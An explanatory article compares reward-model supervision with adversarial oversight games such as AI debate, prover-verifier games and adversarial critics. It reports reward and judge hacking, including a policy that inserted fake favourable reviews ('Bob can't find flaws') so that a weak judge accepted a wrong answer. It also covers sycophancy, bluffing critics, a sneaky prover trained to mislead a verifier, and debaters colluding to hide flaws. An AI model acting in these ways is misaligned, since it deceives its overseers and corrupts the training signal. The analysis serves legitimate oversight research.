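# How adversarial oversight games differ from single-model reward supervision

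## Two ways to produce a training signal

Developers train AI language models partly by reinforcement, in which a model writes an answer, something scores it, and the model shifts towards the kind of answer that scored well. The score can come from single-model reward supervision or from an adversarial oversight game. Under single-model reward supervision, one reward model, judge or critic assesses the answer, and no one is rewarded for contesting it. In an adversarial oversight game, models with opposed rewards argue before a judge, whose verdict determines each model's reward. The best-known game is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

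### The training loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat earns one point when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, heating a cold room earns more than heating a warm one, so the thermostat's rule for choosing shifts toward heating when the room is cold. Researchers call such a rule a policy, and they use the same word for the model in training.

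For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature reading and a complete answer takes the place of a flick of the switch. The policy writes several answers, each gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the wording of the high-scoring answers becomes more probable. A language model, unlike the thermostat, starts with a great deal of knowledge from its earlier training on text, and careless reinforcement can damage it. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift. With prompt $x$ and answer $y$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

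$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was at the start, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Truth and usefulness appear nowhere in this expression. They can influence training only through $r$.

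Sometimes a program can supply $r$. If a maths problem has a known solution, the program compares the policy's final answer with it and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if not. This method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). But no program can check whether a summary is fair or a research plan is sensible, so a person or a model has to judge the output and score it.

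### One scorer and no opponent

The classic source of such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate language model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, using the Bradley–Terry formula to relate comparisons to scores. The reward model then scores answers in place of people during the reinforcement learning stage. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage, according to Lambert.

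A language model can also grade answers by following written instructions. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the grader is usually called a judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a procedure in which the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and replies true or false. The answer earns a fixed number of points if the reply is true and none otherwise. A set of such criteria is called a rubric. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions, and used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to check the model's answers against machine-written rubrics.

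The judge's question can be simpler still. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on competition-style maths problems by asking a smaller model eight times whether each final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes was the reward. They had the true answers but kept them out of this training so that they could measure how far the judge's opinion diverged from the facts. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to rely increasingly on AI judges, because an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), and no person can read that fast enough to keep training going.

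A third arrangement gives the judge an assistant. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on possible errors in the answer. In one example, the request was for a Python function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that a user could bypass this check with a symbolic link or a similarly named directory, and it recommended a more robust one. A human reviewer who might have missed the flaw can then give the answer a lower rating.

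A judge assisted by a critic still counts as single-model supervision here, because the critic's reward does not rise when the judged model's reward falls. For example, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on human ratings of its critiques. They told the raters to favour critiques that were accurate and comprehensive and did not nitpick, so CriticGPT gained nothing by discrediting a good answer.

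### A debate over one maths problem

Kenton and colleagues also ran their maths experiment with an opponent. Under different prompts, the same policy played both a proposer called Alice, who solved the problem, and a critic called Bob, who commented on her solution. Each reasoned privately before writing, and the other player and the judge received only the visible text.

One of their transcripts concerns this problem. The number $y$ is three quarters of $x$, and $x^y = y^x$. When $x + y$ is written as a fraction in lowest terms, what do its numerator and denominator add up to?

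Alice moves first. Taking logarithms turns the second condition into $y \ln x = x \ln y$. Substituting $y = \tfrac{3}{4}x$ gives $\ln x = 4 \ln \tfrac{4}{3}$, so $x = (4/3)^4 = 256/81$ and $y = (4/3)^3 = 64/27$. The sum is $448/81$, and Alice answers 529, which is correct. She also explains how two different numbers can satisfy the condition by studying the function $\ln t / t$, which rises until $t = e$ and then falls.

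Bob then gives his critique, urging the judge to look hard at Alice's derivative of $\ln t / t$ and at what she concludes from it. He is bluffing, since he names no error and there is none.

In the version with a rebuttal, Alice calls the critique baseless, pointing out that the derivative is standard and the analysis of its sign is correct. Shorter debates skip the rebuttal and go straight from critique to verdict.

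Finally, the judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether Alice's original answer is correct. It is supposed to ignore who argued better. The experimenters had deliberately weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning. In this case, it found no valid challenge in the critique and ruled for Alice.

The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward $r$ is the fraction of votes in her favour. Her solution and her rebuttal both earn $r$, and Bob receives $1 - r$. If Alice wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Training then adjusts the policy in both roles, towards solutions that survive and critiques that succeed, while the judge stays fixed.

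Bob's reward does not depend on whether his objection is true, so if the bluff had worked, it would have earned him as much as finding a real mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They compare Bob to a highly motivated attorney who argues his side regardless of the merits, and they point out that developers keep only Alice's first answer at deployment. On this view, Bob is there to make the score more accurate, and his own honesty mostly does not matter.

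Other debates are more symmetrical than the proposer-critic form, in which only one player puts forward an answer. In the simplest version described by Irving and colleagues, two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Suppose a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour, and they begin to hang up on customers with complicated problems. The count goes up and the service gets worse. In machine learning, raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between the true objective that developers care about and the substitute they can measure. Early in training the two usually rise together. Under strong optimisation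 pressure, the policy reaches unusual kinds of answer that the substitute never measured well, and the two stop rising together.

Reward hacking can happen without a judge, as when a coding agent hacks an automatic check by rewriting the tests its program has to pass. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. For example, a student might notice that an examiner gives generous marks to essays with many footnotes, and pad an essay with footnotes that support nothing.

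Kenton and colleagues give an example from the training runs in which Alice had no opponent. Throughout the day a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters in the afternoon. Alice reasoned that any subset of the seven earlier letters might be left, with letter 9 always typed first, and answered $2^7 = 128$. But letter 9 may already be finished by lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the earlier letters are left, there are $k + 2$ possible orders, and adding these up over all the subsets gives 704. After the faulty argument, Alice's answer included favourable reviews, some in the voice of the judge and some in the voice of the absent critic,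 with the line "Bob can't find flaws" among them. The judge retraced the argument, called it sound and accepted 128.

Sycophancy means telling listeners what they want to hear, or what they already believe, at the expense of truth. For example, a friend who found a man's first novel dull might tell him it is ready for publishers because he hopes it is. When the listener also assigns the reward, sycophancy becomes a way to hack the judge. Wang and colleagues group it with long-windedness and polished formatting as a surface feature that tends to accompany high scores and that training can amplify without improving the substance.

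### A judge who knows less than the policy

Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. The easiest are tasks people can do themselves, because a model can learn by imitating people. Next are tasks people cannot do but can recognise when done well. Few people could program a robot's backflip by hand, for example, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. The hardest are tasks where the answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. In the board game Go, a novice cannot tell whether a move proposed by a superhuman program is good.

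A judge's errors cause two problems for training. If the judge cannot tell good work from bad, both get the same reward, and training doesn't move the policy towards good work. If the judge's mistakes also follow a pattern, such as favouring confident prose, some bad answers get more reward than good ones, and training moves the policy towards those bad answers. The second problem is more serious because more training makes it worse. A policy that improves while its judge stays the same gets better at both the task and finding the judge's weaknesses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the problem.

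This situation may soon be common. McAleese and colleagues expected in 2024 that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess models' output reliably. Kenton and colleagues think it natural for a developer to use one generation of models to judge the next, and they chose their own judge with that in mind. The judge got about two thirds of the maths problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

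Debate is meant to help the weaker party. The Go novice cannot assess a move but can watch two strong programs play on from it to the end and count the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, uses the everyday example of choosing where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska. The other says Bali, which sounds warmer and therefore better. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller had thought of none of this but can follow each step. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that theory and experiment would have to show whether such exchanges favour the truth.

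### Training by debate and debating for an answer

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Agents would improve through self-play, in which a model practises against a copy of itself, as programs had already done in Go and chess. They noted that after training, the agent can give its answer without a debate.

Many people know "AI debate" as a technique for getting better answers from models that are already trained, rather than as a way to train them. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave several copies of a chatbot the same question, showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to revise its own. In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy counted 225 gems and the other 595. After reading the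 other's work, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595, which is correct. The copies were looking for a consensus, so none of them could lose. The process used no judge or reward and did not change the models.

People often confuse the two because both are called debate and both produce a transcript of language models criticising one another's answers. The purpose of the 2018 proposal is to use the outcome to change the models, but the transcript does not show whether anyone did so.

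In the DeepMind experiment, the lone-judge and debate versions are very similar. They use the same problems and the same judge, and even the lone judge's instructions mention Bob, as an absent party who wins if Alice is wrong. Debate adds a short text from an opponent and a rule that gives this opponent a reward of $1 - r$. Alice's reward now depends on how well the opponent argues, the opponent gains when she fails, and the judge no longer has to find her mistakes alone.

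## Absolute scores and relative scores

The difference between RLHF and adversarial games is not simply a difference between absolute and relative scoring. Although a reward model grades each answer by itself, RLHF relies on comparisons in two places. Games have a winner and a loser but don't always rank answers against each other, since in the proposer-critic form of debate the proposer has no rival answer to beat. Games therefore can't be assumed to be safer just because they rank answers instead of grading them individually.

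### Scores learned from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula connects people's choices between pairs of answers to the reward model's scores. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $x$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) compares the resulting scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, which also condense many contests into one number per player.

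Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. If a reward model scores two poems 7 and 5, the formula implies that readers prefer the higher-scoring poem 88% of the time. Scores of 107 and 105 would imply the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding any amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to question $x$ leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, even if $c(x)$ differs from question to question. The comparisons therefore cannot determine whether 7 is a good score, or whether a poem with a 7 is better work than a proof with a 4.

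In practice, the scores carry some information across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled the answers to 378 prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores and looked up how helpful human annotators had found them. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of a separate set of answers to the same prompt. This subtraction cannot change the order of the answers to any one prompt, but it made the selected answers less helpful for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest loss came from a model trained on pairwise preferences, which had evidently learned something about which prompts had good answers, although the Bradley–Terry formula does not require this.

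A reward model's score also depends on the data used to train the model. Munos and colleagues point out that the model implicitly compares each answer with the answers in its training data, so training it on different answers can change the score. A chess rating similarly depends on the player's pool of opponents.

### A score for one answer

RLHF is absolute in the sense that, during its reinforcement learning stage, an answer no longer needs to be compared with a second answer to earn a reward.

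If the policy could take any form at all, the one that best balances the expected score against the drift penalty would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is the price of drift, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

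Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores 2 while B scores 1. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker, and A's share rises to 98%. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither figure, because the extra factor also appears in $Z(x)$ and cancels. The scores affect the ideal policy only through the differences between answers to the same question, so the constant that the comparisons left open does not affect it either.

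### Subtracting the group's average

Real training approaches this solution in many small steps, and comparisons matter again in how each step works. The simplest method, REINFORCE, makes each sampled answer more probable in proportion to its reward. If the rewards are all positive, it pushes up every sampled answer, including the bad ones, and relies on pushing the good ones harder. This works on average, but the individual steps are very noisy.

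The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), popularised by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose four answers earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the adjusted rewards, called advantages, are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. Training makes the best answer more probable and the worst less probable, and does not directly change the probability of the other two. *CoRPO* (2025) describes this as measuring performance against sampled peers instead of absolute correctness. If all four answers are wrong but the judge scores one higher than the rest, training still makes that answer more probable.

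Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show how far the comparison goes. Leaving aside some refinements of the full algorithm, they prove that the update is an average, over all pairs of answers in the group, of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_j \mid x)\big]\,(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make $y$ more probable. Every answer is compared with every other, and each comparison moves the model towards the answer with the higher reward and away from the other, in proportion to the gap between their rewards.

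Comparing an answer with only the other members of its group, instead of the whole group, makes no real difference because it multiplies every answer's advantage by the same factor. In the example, the other three answers average 0.5, so the best one leads them by 0.4, which is $4/3$ times its earlier advantage of 0.3. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this division changes what training maximises, while subtracting the mean does not.

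The subtraction is harmless because an ordinary reward model scores each answer independently of the others in its group. On average, the update still points towards a higher expected score, as it would without a baseline. RLHF with GRPO therefore optimizes an absolute score, even though it computes each update from relative scores.

### Training on win rates

Some methods go further and make winning the goal itself. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, replaces the reward model with a preference model. This reads two answers together and estimates the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person would prefer $y$ to $y'$. Training looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

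$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average chance that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The opponent's win rate is $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$, so the game is constant-sum. When both players use $\pi^*$, neither can improve by changing alone, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. Developers can add a drift penalty here too, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game then has exactly one equilibrium.

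One reason to do this is that preferences can form a cycle. Munos and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of people and three answers. One group firmly prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and another prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the remaining pairs. Overall, answer 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each with a probability of two thirds. No set of scores can reproduce this, because every answer would need a higher score than the one it beats. At the equilibrium, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. If the group that prefers 2 to 1 shrinks slightly, a reward model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, and a policy that maximises this score alone gives answer 1 every time, while the equilibrium policy barely changes.

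In practice, the policy plays against close variants of itself. Munos and colleagues draw the second answer from a blend of the current policy and the initial one, or from an average of past versions. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) have the policy play against its version from the previous round. Using 60,000 prompts and a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, they raised a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test by more than 11 points, to 28.5%, after correcting for answer length.

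These methods are games in the mathematical sense, and the players' rewards are as opposed as in a debate. They are not adversarial oversight games as defined here, because the players don't argue. The policy and its opponent each write an answer without seeing the other's, so neither can point out a subtle mistake in the other's answer. At best, the two answers give different results, and the preference model has to determine which is right without help from either player.

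### What a comparison cancels

Flattery is a good test of what relative scoring can achieve by itself. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is

$$s = q + b f + c$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $f$ is the amount of flattery in it, $b$ is the bonus the judge mistakenly gives for each unit of flattery, and $c$ is the judge's general generosity on that question. When answers A and B compete, the verdict depends on

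$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(f_A - f_B)$$

The judge's generosity cancels out of the comparison, and so does flattery if both answers flatter equally. For example, suppose A is one point better than B and $b = 1.5$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 73% of the time whether neither answer flatters or both add one unit of flattery. A judge who falls for flattery can still rank these two answers well.

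But the players can choose how much to flatter. Take two answers of equal quality and let each player either write plainly or add one unit of flattery. A's chances of winning are then:

| | B writes plainly | B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes plainly** | 50% | 18% |
| **A flatters** | 82% | 50% |

A and B each do better by flattering, whatever the other does. Both therefore flatter and win half the time, just as they would have if both had written plainly, but now the user gets a flattering answer whichever one wins. The flattery can keep increasing, because whenever the two flatter equally, either can gain the lead by flattering a little more. It stops increasing only when more flattery would hurt the chance of winning more than help it, for instance because it takes up space needed for the argument or because the judge begins to find it cloying.

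Relative scoring does not weaken the incentive to flatter. A policy rewarded with $s_A$ gains $b$ for each extra unit of flattery, and so does a policy rewarded with $s_A - s_B$. If the reward is the probability of winning, the gain is measured in percentage points, but more flattery still raises the reward. Flattery can also make the worse answer more likely to win. If A is one point better and contains no flattery, its chance of winning falls from 73% to 38% when B adds one unit of flattery.

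Subtracting a group average works the same way. Suppose four answers are equally good, but three contain one unit of flattery and one contains two, and each unit adds 0.1 to the score. The advantages are −0.025 for the first three and +0.075 for the most flattering answer, so training moves the policy towards more flattery. If all four had contained the same amount of flattery, the advantages would all have been zero, and training would not have pushed the policy towards either more or less flattery.

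Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a similar condition for ordinary RLHF. They prove that, at the ideal solution given earlier, a trait becomes more common on a question exactly when it has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers. This means that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ must be higher for answers with the trait than for answers without it. A trait that every answer has to the same degree has zero covariance with this quantity. Similarly, when a reward model learns from human comparisons and a user holds a false belief, the model can learn to favour agreement only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the belief and the other corrects it.

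Accidental errors follow the same rule. Suppose the judge's score for answer $j$ is off by $\xi_j$. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that subtracting the group average leaves an error of $\xi_j - \bar{\xi}$, the answer's own error minus the group's average error. If the judge is equally harsh on every answer, the error cancels out, but independent errors mostly remain. In a group of eight, their variance falls by only an eighth.

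In self-play, answers from a policy and a recent copy of it may be almost equally good, so quality also largely cancels in the comparison, and small differences in style or noise can decide the verdict. *S-SPPO* (2026) identifies a failure of this kind in self-play preference optimisation, where the policy degenerates when the preference model assigns a confident preference between answers that mean the same thing. In a preliminary test, Kenton and colleagues found that a policy hacked the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one.

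### Workers in a tournament

Economists have studied relative rewards for decades, because firms often give a bonus or a promotion to whoever does best. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying workers by rank can lead to the same efficient result as paying them by output, if the workers are indifferent to risk.

Consider two people who sell ice cream on the same beach. Each one's sales are the sum of effort $e$, the weather $u$, which affects both equally, and individual luck $\varepsilon$. Seller A outsells B when

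$$e_A + u + \varepsilon_A > e_B + u + \varepsilon_B$$

A rainy summer hurts both sellers' sales, so paying them by sales would punish them for something they could not control. A prize for the better seller would not, because the weather affects both. Similarly, when a question in model training is so hard that every answer gets a low score, subtracting the group average removes the effect of the difficulty. Ranking can also take less work. *Economic Contests* observes that someone choosing the best English essay need not read all the weaker ones with great care.

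The same inequality shows the main danger, which is that A gains as much from lowering B's sales by one cone as from selling one more. A can therefore win by making better ice cream or by hiding B's scoop. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that firms that reward relative performance have reason to keep pay differences small, because this reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. However, smaller differences also give workers less reason to make an honest effort.

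Something similar can happen in language-model training without any answer "trying" to harm another. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, studied rewards that depend on the other answers in a group, such as a bonus for saying something different. Variety is a joint achievement: when one answer differs from another, both earn the bonus. The subtraction turns this into a rivalry. For groups of $K$ answers, Gao and colleagues prove that the expected GRPO update follows

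$$\text{the answer's own reward} \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \times \text{the total reward of the others}$$

The baseline is harmless in ordinary RLHF because an answer cannot affect the other answers' rewards, so the second term makes no difference. When an answer can affect those rewards, the update favours answers that lower them. With two answers per question, a bonus for being different raises both rewards equally, so it cancels out when they are compared.

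Gao and colleagues tested this by training a nine-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. The reward penalised matching answers so that the model would reproduce minority views as well as the majority one. With two sampled answers per question, GRPO instead made the model give the majority answer almost every time. Its squared error against the human proportions rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. When they credited each answer with its effect on the whole group, the error fell to 0.08. The reward was the same in both runs, so the increase in error came from how GRPO compared the answers.

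Ordinary reward models and Nash learning leave little room for sabotage, because the writer of one answer cannot alter a rival's answer and can at most disparage it without having read it. Debate gives the critic an opportunity for sabotage. In the maths experiment described earlier, Bob receives $1 - r$, so he can increase his reward only by lowering Alice's. This would be sabotage in a workplace, but it can be useful in a debate because Bob has read Alice's solution, and a true objection gives the judge information that a second, separately written solution might not.

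Alice's reward is hardly relative, because it is the share of votes that her answer is correct, whether or not she has an opponent. Relative scoring therefore cannot explain why debate might be safer for training her. Any advantage has to come from what the judge learns from Bob's critique.

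## Opposed rewards, and what happens when they are not fully opposed

A critic's incentives affect what a judge can learn from its critique. A health inspector on a fixed salary and the owner of a competing restaurant might write very different reports on the same kitchen. When the critic is a model, its developers set its incentives by writing the rule that assigns rewards to critiques.

### Five ways to reward a critic

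Early critic models had no opponent. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques. When one summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, for example, the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. The models also learned to predict whether people would mark a critique as helpful, which let the researchers pick the best of several. With the models' help, people found about 50% more flaws. The critic was not trained with a reward, so it had no incentive to be harsh or lenient.

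Two years later, CriticGPT did receive a reward, for critiques that people would rate highly. A rater who has not found a bug cannot tell which critique missed it, so McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code, describe them, and then rate critiques of the altered code. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse. Critics that caught more bugs also invented more, and even with these ratings the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

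In zero-sum debate, Bob's reward depends only on whether the verdict goes against Alice, so a fair critique that doesn't change the verdict earns him nothing extra.

The players' rewards are not always opposed if the critic can choose a side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic reads a proposed answer and then declares whether it agrees. If the critic endorses the answer, both players win when the judge accepts it and lose when the judge rejects it.

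In prover-verifier games, the judge learns too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on school maths problems with known answers. A larger model, the prover, then wrote solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. Its reward was highest when the verifier gave a high score to a correct solution in the helpful role, or to an incorrect one in the sneaky role. The next round's verifier trained on a mixture that included these new solutions, so its training covered the prover's latest ways of misleading it.

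Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the tax by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check.

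The fifth design, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic (RLAC), keeps the rewards fully opposed but takes the decision away from a persuadable judge. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, had one model write short biographies and a critic name one fact in each that was probably false. An automatic validator then compared that fact with Wikipedia. If the fact was false, the critic earned 1 and the writer 0. If it was true, the writer earned 1 and the critic 0. For programs, the critic proposed a test case that the code might fail. In symbols, training looks for

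$$\max_{\pi_g}\ \min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

where the writer $\pi_g$ produces answer $a$ to prompt $s$, the critic $\pi_c$ chooses a check $c$, and $R$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. A perfect critic would always choose a check that the answer fails, if there were one, so only a flawless answer would be safe.

Checking one well-chosen fact takes less work than checking every fact. With an eight-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. A method that verified every fact reached 87% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC.

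| Design | The answering model earns reward for | The critic or verifier earns reward for | Who or what decides | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single critic (Saunders and colleagues; McAleese and colleagues) | Nothing in this exchange | Nothing in the 2022 version; high ratings in CriticGPT | Human raters | Separate |
| Zero-sum debate (Kenton and colleagues) | The judge's acceptance, $r$ | The judge's rejection, $1-r$ | A weaker, fixed judge | Fully opposed |
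| Critic free to agree (Elasky and colleagues) | The judge's acceptance | A verdict that matches the critic's stance | A weaker, fixed judge | Opposed only if the critic objects |
| Prover-verifier game (Kirchner and colleagues) | Convincing the verifier with a correct solution (helpful role) or an incorrect one (sneaky role) | Telling correct solutions from incorrect ones | Known answers, together with the verifier's score | Verifier allied with the helpful role and opposed to the sneaky one |
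| RLAC (Wu and colleagues) | Passing the check that the critic chose | Choosing a check that the answer fails | An outside validator | Fully opposed |

Elasky and colleagues used their format to label answers, not for training, so its entries describe winning and losing instead of a training reward.

### Why an inconclusive debate should not cost both players

The researchers who proposed debate made the game zero-sum, but *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that they mentioned this only briefly and did not analyse it. In July 2020 the researcher Vojtěch Kovařík argued that the game must be zero-sum when a debate is meant to help a person find flaws in an AI's answer. Many changes that look like improvements would make the game no longer zero-sum. For instance, holding both sides responsible if everyone leaves confused might be sensible in a company meeting,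 but in a debate between AI systems it can give a player a reason to hide a flaw.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating, and the winner earns 1 and the loser 0. Halfway through, Bob notices a flaw in Alice's argument that is real but hard to explain. If he keeps silent, each wins half the time. If he raises it, there is a 40% chance that the judge won't understand it and the debate will end without a result. Otherwise, Bob wins 75% of the time. So if Bob raises the flaw, he wins 45% of the time overall and Alice wins 15%.

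If an inconclusive debate gives each player half a point, the rewards always add up to one. Bob then expects $0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65$ from speaking and 0.50 from silence, so he speaks. If an inconclusive debate gives both players nothing, he expects only 0.45 from speaking, so he stays silent. Alice also prefers his silence, which raises her expected reward from 0.15 to 0.50. The judge never hears about the flaw, and Alice's flawed argument wins half the time. If an inconclusive debate took one point from each player, Bob would expect only 0.05 from speaking.

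More generally, let $c$ be the chance that the judge gets lost, $v$ Bob's chance of winning if the judge follows, and $k$ each player's reward for an inconclusive debate. When silence would leave the players level, Bob gains by speaking if

$$(1-c)\,v + c\,k > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$ this simplifies to $v > \tfrac{1}{2}$, so Bob should raise any flaw that would help him once the judge understood it, however confusing it is at first. With $k = 0$ and a 40% risk of confusion, he needs a winning chance above 83%, and if the risk reaches 50% he should never speak. The penalty therefore discourages the subtlest objections first, which are the ones a weak judge is least likely to think of alone.

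Fully opposed rewards do not guarantee that a player reveals every flaw. If Bob already expects to win 90% of the time, he has little reason to risk making a confusing point. His silence does less harm here, because Alice will probably lose anyway.

Rewards can stay opposed when a game allows draws, as long as a draw divides the same total. In preliminary DeepMind runs, however, debates that allowed draws did no better than a judge alone, and neither did debates with a critic that was not learning. RLAC may help explain the second result. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, a four-billion-parameter writer learned to avoid its objections by writing less. The average number of correct facts in a biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8, whereas training against a learning critic raised it to 21.6. The share of facts that were correct was about the same with either critic, so the difference would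 not have been visible from that score alone.

### Collusion

In the example above, the scoring rule rewards silence. It would be more worrying if two players agreed, openly or tacitly, not to attack each other even when the rules reward an attack. Two copies of one model, or one model playing both roles, might seem especially likely to do this.

Within a single constant-sum game, no such agreement can benefit both players. Their rewards satisfy $R_A + R_B = 1$, so whatever Alice gains from Bob's silence comes out of his reward, and he can take it back by breaking the agreement. This holds even if neither player is honest.

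Over a hundred games, the rewards likewise add up to a hundred. If Alice and Bob take turns sparing each other, each might average one half, the same as two equal players would get by fighting. A small penalty for fighting can therefore make a truce attractive. Suppose each player loses 0.05 by attacking thoroughly, perhaps because long critiques are penalised, as in the DeepMind experiment. Fighting then yields 0.45 each and a truce 0.50. A player could still gain by breaking the truce in a single game, but over a long series the fear of retaliation could sustain it, much as the owners of two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high without ever speaking.

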